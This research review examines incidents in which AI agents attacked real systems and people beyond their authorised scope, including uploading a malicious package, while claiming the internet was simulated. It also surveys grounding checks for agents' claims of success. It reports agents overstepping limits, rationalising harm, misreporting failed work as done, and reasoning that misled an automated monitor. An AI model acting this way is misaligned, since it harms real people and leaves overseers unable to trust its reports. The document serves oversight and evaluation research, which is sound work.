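Impossible tasks may be another cause. The research model's target had disappeared, Opus 4.6 had cut itself off from its target, and Opus 4.7 had attacked the right machine unsuccessfully for about 1,800 actions before it looked elsewhere. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. An agent in this position can continue only if it finds a new target and a reason why attacking it is acceptable.

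Allowing a model to quit makes a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit as soon as its target became unreachable and seven more times afterward, but the quit command did not work. Impossible tasks do not fully explain this behavior, however, since some of AISI's agents went beyond what was allowed even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

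Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a more general cause: training may favour models that reach conclusions partly because acting on them helps to finish the task, whether or not they are true. AISI could not test this because it had little information about how the models were trained. Anthropic's training data offer mixed support. Anthropic flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of episodes across five models. In Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the most common form was the argument that the tests would not check for a violation (42%), while "this isn't real" made up 0.5%. The simulation excuse may therefore be one version of a wider tendency to reason away obstacles. But these rates did not rise during training either, which counts against the idea that training steadily rewards such reasoning.

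The most direct evidence is that Mythos 5 was trained without "alignment environments", such as tasks with a genuine obstacle in which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had built a few of these environments and trained one version of the model with them and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found more usable. There was also weak evidence that the environments made models lazy. Anthropic now regards leaving them out as a mistake.

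To measure the effect, Anthropic used 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, which an AI grader scored from 1 (best) to 10. It took a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and compared two ways of continuing from it:

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint halfway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

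This is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, but the environments may not explain the whole difference. The released Mythos 5 also had a reward that discouraged unnecessary clarifying questions, which could have made it less likely to stop and ask.

The score also doesn't predict harm very well. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 on biased reasoning, yet in a simulated hacking exercise it took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had mean scores of about 1.7 and 1.6, and took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs. Harm probably depends on a model's persistence and skill as well as the quality of its reasoning.

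Some of the improvement in newer models may also come from recognising tests. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. More recent Claude models considered this much more often and took fewer unsanctioned actions. AISI therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over when the models do not suspect a test.

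### Taking real results for fakes

An agent can also distrust its tools when they are working properly. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios in which another AI model wrote the tools' replies. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in fewer than 10%.

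Astra judged its surroundings correctly but still broke the rules. It tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 32% of runs, the second-highest rate after Mythos 5's 60%. Nobody was at risk, but the instructions did not allow these attacks even in a simulation.

Every model except Astra stated more often that the online services it reached were real than that they were simulated. The services were simulated, but the reasoning behind the wrong answer was sometimes good. In one passage, Mythos 5 argued that a valid certificate proved it was talking to the real GitHub, a code-sharing site. That would normally be strong evidence, but the simulator had invented everything, including the result of the certificate check. An agent can't fully settle whether its tools return real results by running checks through those same tools. In another passage, Mythos 5 concluded that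 GitHub's replies were made up.

Believing that tool results are fabricated would be dangerous in real work because those results are an agent's main evidence about the outside world. An agent that maintains a company's servers might see a warning that a disk is nearly full, decide that a tester wrote it, and carry on until the server fails. A second warning would not help, since the agent could dismiss it for the same reason. An agent that believes it is working in a perfect replica could also dismiss repeated warnings.

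How often this happens outside tests is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. That figure does not measure how often the suspicion changed what a model did. It is also not comparable with Astra's 89%, which comes from simulated hacking exercises.

Penalising a model for correctly stating that a test is simulated could teach it to hide the thought, while rewarding the statement could strengthen the habit that may have misled Mythos 5. A more promising approach is to make the model's behaviour depend less on whether it believes its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic objects to the inference that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, whether or not the surroundings are simulated. AISI likewise recommends that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says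 its surroundings are simulated.

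## Whether an agent believes what it says

Claude Mythos 5 wrote many times that the internet it was attacking was simulated. These statements are evidence of what it believed, but not proof. An agent can write one thing and act as if another were true, and its activations may contain information that it neither mentions nor uses.

### Three things called belief

The agent's stated belief is what it writes in its reasoning or answers, which in the failed backup was "Backup verified." The belief its actions presuppose is whatever would have to be true for them to make sense. Deleting 40,000 old records presupposes that a copy exists. The encoded belief is what researchers can read from the agent's activations, which might still contain a trace of the password error.

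An agent's statements, actions and internal activations can each mislead as evidence of what it believes. A statement may leave something out or depend on who is asking. An action is usually consistent with several beliefs because it also depends on what the agent wants. For example, an agent might delete records because it does not mind losing them. A signal in the activations may have no effect on what the agent does.

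*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the three differed. A user asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so the user would assume that the tool had agreed. Its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran and relied on that figure more than on the tool's result. Signs that something was wrong appeared in the activations only when the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone.

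### Three explanations for "this is simulated"

Suppose an agent says that its target is simulated and carries on attacking it. It may have made an honest error, weighing the evidence fairly and reaching the wrong conclusion. It may have engaged in biased reasoning, reading the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Or it may be indifferent, so that it would do the same thing whether the target was real or not. These explanations predict different results:

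| Test | Honest error | Biased reasoning | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add signs that the target is real | The agent becomes less sure and more cautious | The agent explains the signs away | The agent may mention the signs but acts as before |
| Prove that the target is real | The agent stops | The agent stops or looks for another excuse | The agent continues |
| Look at its mistakes about the evidence | They go in both directions | They favour continuing | They have no particular direction |

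An agent can be both biased and indifferent. Bias might determine what it concludes, while indifference determines how it treats any remaining doubt. An agent could also be lying, but Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Honest error already poorly explained Mythos 5's behavior, because fresh copies of the model judged that most of the same tool results came from real systems. Anthropic ran further experiments to test whether the model's answers followed the evidence and whether it acted in line with those answers.

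### Questioning the agent partway through

Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI attack by cutting off the transcript at many points, adding a message from a human, and sampling the model's reply. One question was whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the model committed to uploading the malicious package, around action 70. It stayed near 60% until about action 170, then fell to about 15% by action 250. After the first compaction, at about action 870, it dropped almost to zero, and it was still near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400.

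Most of the evidence was against a simulation, though an honest agent could have become surer that it was in one if the evidence for it had kept growing. The model was most willing to acknowledge a risk just as it chose the harmful plan, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it knowingly accepted a possibility of harm. The second compaction, at about action 1,690, raised the share from near zero to about 40%. Nothing had changed in the outside world, so the answers evidently depended a good deal on how the context described the situation.

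The answers also depended on the supposed audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to the ordinary question, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans. Alternatively, the word "private" may imply that there is something to confess. The model was also slightly less likely to acknowledge harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after other actions (17%). Anthropic considers both effects small.

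When the model did admit some risk, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance", Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

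Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one cannot be an honest report. That is a little too strong, since people sometimes correct a careless estimate. But the model had received no new evidence between the two answers. It had only learned that its admission was hard to reconcile with what it was doing, and in most cases it changed the admission rather than the plan.

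The other models responded differently. Anthropic told the internal research model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. All its answers accepted at least part of this criticism, and 28% went on to conclude that the environment was real. However, because the criticism was in the question, the model may sometimes have accepted it just to agree with the user. Claude Opus 4.7 usually said at first that it had permission to attack the real company. When Anthropic asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover such a system.

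Such answers show what a model can conclude when asked about something, but not necessarily what it had concluded while it was working. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a question can prompt the model to combine clues that it had not put together before. Opus 4.7 may never have considered who had given permission until Anthropic asked.

### Changing the evidence

If a belief guides an agent's actions, changing the belief should change the actions. Anthropic tested this by resampling Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was exploring the services it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the malicious upload. In some replays, the preceding tool output contained extra signs that the internet was real, such as details of genuine certificates, and in others it contained signs of a simulation. The model then continued for five turns, with another Claude model simulating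 the tools.

At action 67, signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays regardless of the evidence. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of replays. In one replay, the model wrote that it was probably looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

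This may not be indifference, because a model can say that a target might be real without concluding that someone could get hurt. When Anthropic asked about real-world effects at the end of these replays, the model acknowledged them in 17% of replays with signs of reality, 10% of unedited ones, and 3% of those with signs of a simulation. These rates have wide margins of error and are far below the 88% peak in the earlier round of questions, although both experiments covered the same part of the run. This gap supports Anthropic's advice to trust comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates.

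Mythos 5 did respond to proof. When Anthropic added a log line stating that the server was "live" on the public internet and not an emulated service or a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A completely indifferent agent would have carried on. Mythos 5 seems to have disregarded the possibility that the server was real until it was certain, so it could continue as long as any doubt remained.

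Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise supports this interpretation. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors. An indifferent agent would have no need to keep calling something fake. This evidence is limited because everything in the exercise was fake, so the model was right whenever it called something fake.

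The internal research model's actions depended more closely on what it wrote. Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had recognised a real company and stopped, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning for it with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off in every replay. It did so in 14% of replays with a neutral opening and in none with a statement that the internet was simulated. The model's stated belief could therefore control its behaviour, but it rarely concluded by itself that the situation was real, even when it could see the company's name.

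Some of Mythos 5's persistence may have had little to do with what it believed. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when it had just read the reminder, but in only 55% when it had taken one more turn since, and in 40% after three turns. Its recent actions quickly came to outweigh the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

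### When answers change but behaviour does not

Järviniemi and colleagues found a larger gap between words and actions when they replayed AISI's incident. They compacted the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the maintainer's project. The model's own summary had described real people as "personas", so the team replaced such words throughout. They then added up to 16 clarifications. Among other things, these stated that:

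- the model was on the live public internet;
- it had found the maintainer only because some keywords happened to match the theme of the exercise;
- the attack would affect real people;
- the maintainer was outside the authorised scope;
- nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag.

The team let the model continue from each version of the summary with simulated tools, and separately asked it direct questions about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 runs. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

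The model gave the right answer when asked, so honest error cannot explain this. Single-minded pursuit of the flag doesn't fully explain it either, because according to one of the clarifications, the attack would not reach the flag. The summary still contained a ranked list of next steps, including a plan for submitting the malicious code, and part of the reason may be that the model followed that plan without reconsidering it in light of the new facts. Such contradictory summaries are probably uncommon, and developers normally state the scope in the instructions instead. But an agent resuming work from its own notes could easily face a milder version of this conflict.

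Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. On this view, the model has learned to recognise harm when asked about it but does not reliably apply that knowledge while working. The team had too little information about the training to test this.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly in part because it more often suspected an alignment test. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour also depended on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent for the others.

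Attacking models reasoned explicitly about the harm in between 11% and 57% of the runs where an attack continued, depending on the model. A model that doesn't mention harm may be indifferent to it, or it may not have thought about it.

The justifications provide better evidence of bias. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the team catalogued favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The number of these arguments per answer also rose as the attack went on, even though the summary contained all 16 clarifications. Over the same turns, the model increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task.

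The researchers knew that the maintainer was real, so they may have spotted bad arguments for the wrong answer more readily than bad arguments for the right one. That could exaggerate how one-sided the catalogue is, but it would not explain why the same model used more of these arguments the longer it had been attacking.

In another test, the team told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real and report back. Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded the maintainer was real. But the investigation took place in a simulation, so it is unclear what a reasonable investigator should have concluded.

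### How researchers turn activations into words

Questions prompt new reasoning and actions fit several beliefs, so Anthropic also examined the activations of Mythos 5. One of its tools was the natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary language. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor:

1. Researchers take the activation *h* that the model under study computes at one token, in a middle-to-late layer.
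2. The verbalizer receives *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt. It writes a description, *z*, without seeing the text that the original model was reading.
3. The reconstructor reads only *z* and tries to rebuild the activation. The result is *ĥ*.
4. The error is the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

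Both models start as copies of the model under study. They first practise on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, because a verbalizer without this preparation produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the quality of the reconstruction as

1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of *h* from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the mean activation every time, and a score of 1 is perfect. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions captured much but not all of the information in the activations.

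A description must contain information about the activation for the reconstructor to use it, but it does not have to be true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* raises this objection, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer often makes things up. When they tested it on a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. It was more reliable about general themes than about details, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

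Researchers cannot check a claim about what a model thinks as directly as they can check a claim about a text, so the team tested the tool indirectly. They changed how likely a model was to suspect that it was being evaluated, for example by making the prompts more realistic, and checked whether the tool's descriptions changed accordingly. They generally did, even when the model wrote nothing about an evaluation. This is good evidence that the tool can detect unspoken suspicion, but its readings are not probabilities. If 20% of transcripts show a signal, that does not mean the model thought there was a 20% chance it was being tested.

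The template lens is simpler. For each word *w* on a fixed list, researchers average the model's activations just before that word in a large collection of texts. This average is the template, *t*. They then measure how closely a new activation points in the same direction:

similarity = (*h* · *t*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*t*‖)

A template's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the vector for the model's state. If the template for "perhaps" scores highly, the model's state resembles the state it is usually in before writing "perhaps", even if it writes something else. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of such tools for open models, includes a list of 13,174 words and phrases for Qwen3.6-27B.

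The lens can detect only the concepts on its list, and it often misses those. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) tested it on 2,400 sentences that a model could complete only by first working out an unstated concept, such as "black hole" on the way to "event horizon". Averaged over five open models, the lens ranked the right concept among its top ten in 21.7% of cases. Single words such as "perhaps" may be easier to detect, but the result suggests that a missing signal does not prove a thought was absent.

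Unspoken judgements of this kind can influence behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) used a related tool, the Jacobian lens, to estimate which words an activation makes a model more likely to say later. During some alignment tests, the lens picked up "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. An unspoken suspicion that the situation was fake made the model behave better in those tests, whereas in the hacking incidents the stated belief served as a reason to behave worse.

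### What the activations of Mythos 5 contained

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe and entered a test card number. According to the description, a real Stripe page had loaded.

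This may mean that the model had registered that it was on the real internet. But "real" could also mean that the page was working properly rather than showing an error message or a blank screen. A model could register that and still treat the page as part of a simulation. Anthropic does not report how often the same signal appears when a model correctly writes that its environment is simulated, so it is hard to tell how far the 19% exceeds what the tool would produce anyway. In the other 81% of cases, the tool found no conflict with what the model had written.

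The template lens gave a weaker result. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The model had written no such words. This difference suggests slightly more doubt than the text expressed, but not a firm hidden belief that the internet was real.

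Anthropic also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder's descriptions indicated rationalization on at least ten tokens in at least three of five runs. One described the model as "building a justification for continuing".

Anthropic points out a harmless reading of this. The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards. The phrase "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise that text rather than reveal a hidden motive.

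The research model's answers do not rule this reading out. When Anthropic asked the model whether it would go ahead if it were certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued with its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Ten of the 210 contained stable signs of rationalization. Anthropic found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But a model that stops has no reason to justify continuing, so this difference would also be expected under the harmless reading. If the comparison covered only the 15 remaining answers, then at the same rate fewer than one would be expected to contain such signs.

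Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Amplifying or removing the "real" signal to see whether the model's actions change would be a stronger test. The Jacobian lens researchers did this with "fake" and "fictional", but Anthropic reports no such test on Mythos 5.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its July account

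In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic based this on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet simulated. By September, it had concluded that it should have been more cautious, because the models' own statements were the only evidence for this belief. It said its first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

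The July account treated a stated belief as the cause of the attacks. Later experiments undermined this for Mythos 5, because the model's statements did not follow the evidence and making it less sure of them hardly changed what it did. The account was also wrong about Opus 4.7, which had recognised its target as a real company.

In place of its July account, Anthropic now describes Mythos 5's reasoning as biased and its behaviour as reckless, meaning that the model was willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm, but it does not claim that the model secretly knew the truth. Neither description requires deciding what the model really believed, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to hold a belief.

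Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors in much the same way. When the monitor could read that reasoning, it treated the targets as simulated and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

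## Grounding checks: testing claims against sources, logs and the state of the world

A grounding check tests an agent's claim against a document, a log of tool calls or the system the agent was supposed to change. Like Anthropic's monitor after it lost access to Mythos 5's reasoning, it relies on evidence other than the agent's own account. In the backup case, opening the 20-byte file would have been enough to show that the backup had failed.

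### Checking one claim at a time

An agent's report usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole report is of little use. A claim-by-claim check has four steps:

1. Split the output into claims that can be true or false independently. "I backed up the database and deleted the old records" contains two.
2. Find the evidence for each claim, such as a passage in a document, a line in a log or the current contents of a folder.
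3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent about it.
4. Accept the claim, correct it or stop.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a checker that compares each claim with short, overlapping pieces of the source text, then with the whole text, using the first result as a guide. It also links each claim to the relevant passage so that a person can look it up.

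A claim that contradicts the evidence needs a different response from one that adds details the evidence lacks. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) calls the first "evident conflict" and the second "baseless information". If an agent reports 200 deletions and the log shows 300, the report needs correcting. If the log has no entries about deletions, they may not have happened, or the checker may be reading the wrong log, so the agent should look for better evidence before relying on the claim.

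*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) adapts the procedure to agents. It instructs an AI judge to trace each claim to an observation, a tool output or earlier context. The judge should be suspicious of phrases such as "as we determined earlier" when no earlier step determined anything, and of code that prints a description of what a tool would do without calling the tool. The weak point in this rule is earlier context, which includes the agent's own statements. The judge can end up accepting one unsupported statement as evidence for the next unless it traces statements such as "Backup verified" to the command that supposedly verified the backup.

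### Why a high score can hide a serious error

Developers often reduce the results of a check to one number. RAGAS and TruLens, two tools for evaluating AI outputs that *InterpDetect* (2025) used for comparison, both give a response a score between 0 and 1. The simplest such score is

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose an agent deletes old customer records and makes ten claims in its report. Nine are correct, including the database's name, the start time and the disk space freed. The tenth, that it deleted only records older than five years, is false, because it also deleted the records of 300 current customers. If the score is the share of claims that are correct, the report scores 0.9.

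Another agent deletes the right records but reports the start time, the finish time and the log's length slightly wrong. It scores 0.7, although its user has lost nothing. The first agent could raise its score to 0.95 by adding ten more correct details, since 19 of its 20 claims would then be supported.

The score treats every claim as equally important. If a wrong detail does 1 unit of harm and the false claim about the deletion does 1,000, the first report's errors do 1,000 units of harm and the second's do 3. An alternative is to count the whole answer as unfaithful if it contains a single unsupported sentence, but that rule would reject both reports, even though the second has only minor errors. For agents, it makes more sense to identify the claims on which an irreversible action depends and require support for each one, whatever the average score.

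### How accurate are checks against documents?

Most research on groundedness detectors tests whether a document supports a model's claim. A common measure is balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

*HalluGuard* (2025) lists results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people labelled the claims. A detector that accepts every claim scores 50%. MiniCheck-7B, a small model built to check claims against sources, averaged 77.4%, and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6%. Both scored only about 60% on the hardest dataset and about 90% on the easiest.

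When unsupported claims are rare, most of the claims flagged by a detector with 77% accuracy are actually supported. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and the detector classifies 77% of each kind correctly. It catches about 39 of the 50 but also flags about 219 of the 950 supported claims, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. A user who has to review every flag may soon stop checking them.

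Detectors also do worse on hallucinations that models produce naturally than on those they were told to write. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared detectors using F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations found. On a benchmark where researchers had told a model to write false answers, a detector trained on similar examples reached 0.996. On three benchmarks of natural hallucinations, no detector reached 0.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to judge the answers, had the best score on the team's own benchmark, TRIVIA+, at 0.694. It found 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of its flags were wrong.

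The detectors did worse on long sources. The same judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The terminal logs in HalluWorld were at least 30,000 characters long. These detectors used models from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. People also find the task hard. Chen and colleagues combined several annotators' labels because individual annotators, after training, were right only about 77% of the time.

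A more recent test is *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which evaluates a model trained to make calibrated judgements. Across six sets of hallucination tests, its median AUC was 0.82 with a general method and 0.87 with questions aimed at this type of error (chance is 0.5). Some remaining errors show how much detection depends on reading a sentence in context. Jev leaned towards flagging a reply that mentioned a false detail only to retract it, but accepted as faithful an answer with a death toll that was absent from its source.

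### Checking what the agent did

A tool log can settle some claims without a judge. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the harness write a receipt for every tool call and sign it so that nobody, including the agent, can alter it unnoticed. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes (short codes that change if the data change) of the input and output. Software for each tool also extracts facts such as names, prices and dates. If the agent reports five search results and the receipt records three, the mismatch is plain. If a claimed call has no receipt, it never happened. A receipt that the agent never mentions may point to a result it left out.

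Such a check would have caught an agent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that had to email a new employee the staff handbook. The agent wrote that the handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. Another agent was booking flights on a website. It clicked a button, waited without looking at the resulting page, and wrote "Perfect!" It then added two flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed" and reported that the booking was complete. The log contained nothing that confirmed or contradicted the booking, because the agent had never viewed a confirmation. That lack of evidence should have been enough to keep the flights out of the calendar.

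Reading the whole transcript is a weak check on an agent's claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which an agent claimed success but the final state of the database showed that the task had failed. Such false successes made up 45% of failures in simulated airline customer service and 47% in retail. Five AI judges read a sample of the transcripts and tried to tell the false successes from real ones. Their AUC was at most 0.65 under every prompt, including one that gave the full task specification. Confident closing words made the judges much more likely to believe that the agent had finished.

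A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It could help choose which runs to inspect, but it had only learned the typical wording of false successes and could not check whether a refund had gone through. Advani labelled the failures mainly by their closing words, so some of the claims may have been true of one step in a task that failed at another. False success was much rarer in telecom support, at 3% of failures. This may be because a simulated user could check the result independently, but the domains also differ in other ways.

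### Comparing the system before and after

The most direct way to check whether an agent changed something is to inspect the thing itself. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, did this for 224 office tasks in replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Their software copies the database before and after each run and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or modified. The task's authors have specified in advance which changes should occur. A run passes only if

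all expected changes occurred **and** no unexplained change occurred

The second condition is a closed-world rule. The specification defines which changes the task requires and which to ignore, such as automatic timestamps, and any other change fails the task. An agent that makes all the right changes but also deletes an unrelated file gets no credit. Applied to the customer database, the rule would expose the 300 extra deletions even if the rest of the report was accurate.

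In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise research files in a Box "hub", a feature newer than the training data of most of the models tested. The model tried a different feature, received empty responses and reported success. When the prompt included the relevant documentation, it created the hub, added the files and checked the contents. Across nine models, this documentation reduced the share of runs that an AI judge labelled as containing hallucinations by 21 percentage points. Evidently, agents sometimes invent successes when they don't know how to do the task.

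State comparison is harder outside a test. Somebody has to specify the expected changes, and on a live database other people's edits would show up as unexplained changes unless the system also recorded who made them. The comparison also happens after the agent acts, so it can't prevent a deletion. Before an irreversible step, the system has to check the conditions for taking it, such as whether the backup can be restored.

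### When the software says the light is off

A database can also be wrong about the physical world. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ran the same smart-home commands in a simulator and on real lights. The simulator passed all 240 trials used to calibrate the method. The team then checked each trial on the real system in four ways:

| Check on the real system | Failures in 240 trials |
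|---|---|
| Completion, as first reported | 240 |
| State reported by the software | 20 |
| Light seen by a camera | 42 |
| State after the light had settled | 0 |

All four could be called "success", but they concern different things at different times. The first check failed every time because it came too early. In a later test with an agent, the immediate reply also showed the state before the command. The camera failures lasted less than a second and occurred when the system switched lights off. In a pilot, the camera image still showed the light on in all five trials with a check a tenth of a second after the command. The lights always ended up in the right state, so a claim such as "the light is off" can be checked only if it specifies a time.

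Zhan and colleagues call the chance that something fails in reality after passing in simulation the false clearance risk:

P(fails in reality | passes in simulation)

The figure for the camera check was 42/240, or 17.5%. A brief delay is harmless for a lamp, but an agent that relied on the same kind of report for a heater could leave the heater on.

A camera can be wrong too, so the team first tested whether the camera could tell on from off. The difference in brightness had to be large compared with the normal variation between frames. If daylight or a change in exposure spoiled the picture, the system abstained rather than count the trial as agreement. A second simulator could not replace the camera, because it never disagreed with the first on any case both could judge, and both missed the same kinds of physical failure.

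The failure rates apply to one home. At two other sites, the reported state was never wrong in the trials, because the software updated it only after the device had confirmed the change. The cameras at those sites were too slow to detect failures lasting less than a second.

### When a claim matches a false source

The main objection to grounding checks is that a claim can match its source and still be false. If the source is wrong, an agent that follows it faithfully repeats the error, and the claim passes the check. A forged web page or a false statement in trusted instructions can cause this, but so can an ordinary software fault.

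Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, built a test system for an agent that emailed clients of a fictional asset manager, and found four such faults during the pilot:

- A search in a format that the system didn't recognise returned an empty list instead of an error.
- The system ignored misspelled field names, so a search meant to select some contacts could return all of them.
- Every portfolio lookup returned the same plausible figures.
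- A broad search returned the 50 contacts who best met the rules, so the agent never saw most of the people it should not have emailed.

After the first fault, an agent that reported "No clients match" would have scored 1 for groundedness. The log would have supported the claim, and the signature on any receipt would have been valid. Voroshilov invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45.

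One way to check is with an independent observation, one that would not fail for the same reason. The agent could count the matching records directly in the database, or search for a client known to exist, since an empty result would then expose the fault. Repeating the original search would not help because it could fail the same way. The two simulators in SimVerity were separate programs but failed together. The camera could reveal the error because it did not depend on what the software reported about the light.

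The other answer is to make failures explicit. An unrecognised search should return an error, and a misspelled filter should stop the search. Voroshilov made these changes and wrote a script with 15 checks to run before each experiment. These measures work only for faults that someone has thought of. Voroshilov found the fault in the order of the contacts by looking for ways the system might be making the agent appear safer than it was, not through a failing test.

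*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes what happens when failures aren't reported explicitly in a working AI personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs. A logging bug saved an error page where the agent expected news. The agent turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user as a routine update. A claim-by-claim check might have caught this, because an error page doesn't support a story about an industry crisis. The system's 4,286 tests did not check whether sources supported the agent's claims, and people reading its output caught about 70% of its silent failures. These figures come from one system, whose operator classified the failures with an AI assistant.

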